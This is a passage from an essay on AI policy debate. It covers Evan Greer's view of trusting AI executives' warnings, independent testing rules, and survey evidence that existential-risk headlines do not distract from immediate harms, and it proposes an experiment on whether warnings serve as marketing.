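Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer wants Congress to pass strict rules and to consult independent experts and affected communities when writing them.

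If nothing the billionaires say can be trusted, it's odd to trust their warnings about the danger. Greer's position makes more sense if the evidence for that danger comes from other sources. She mentions harm the companies have already done, and her group has campaigned for years against the use of AI in surveillance and war.

Some rules are useful whichever side is right about the companies' motives. For example, a law requiring independent testing before release would give the companies much of what they asked for in September if they are sincere, and testers could find and publish any exaggeration. Public Citizen made a similar demand when it criticized the letter.

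This doesn't work for every rule. A long ban on new models would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be small. Greer also warns against rules that undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies, aims that can conflict with safety. Strict tests cost money that a volunteer project doesn't have, and nobody can recall a model after it has been released for download. Her statement is a few sentences long and doesn't say how to handle these conflicts.

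### What do the warnings do to people who hear them?

Much of this debate depends on testable claims about psychology. Serazio thinks fear helps sell AI, Jones thinks repeated warnings make people stop listening, and Shoker thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

Shoker's claim has been tested fairly well. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. All groups worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

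So distraction doesn't seem to be a big problem for ordinary readers. But Shoker may have been thinking of politicians and journalists, who have limited time. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also very different from living through a week when one subject dominates the news. And the experiments compared different messages but not different sources, so they can't show whether people discount a warning because it comes from an AI company.

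A small change to the design would deal with that. Researchers could show everyone the same warning but attribute it to OpenAI for some people, to a researcher who had quit for others, and to a government agency for the rest. They could then ask whether people believed the warning, whether they would buy shares in OpenAI, and which laws they would support. If attributing the warning to OpenAI raised interest in the shares but left belief unchanged, that would be very good evidence for criti-hype.

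Warnings may have little room to increase public support for regulating AI. Jones cites a figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that 89% of the public supports regulation. The warnings could still make people care more about the issue or want stricter rules, and they may affect lawmakers more than the public. Sanders announced his bill the day after Coxon's post, although he had already been calling for regulation.

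The effect on investors is the hardest to see, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in September. Once they do, anyone can check how the share price moves on the day a chief executive warns of an AI catastrophe.
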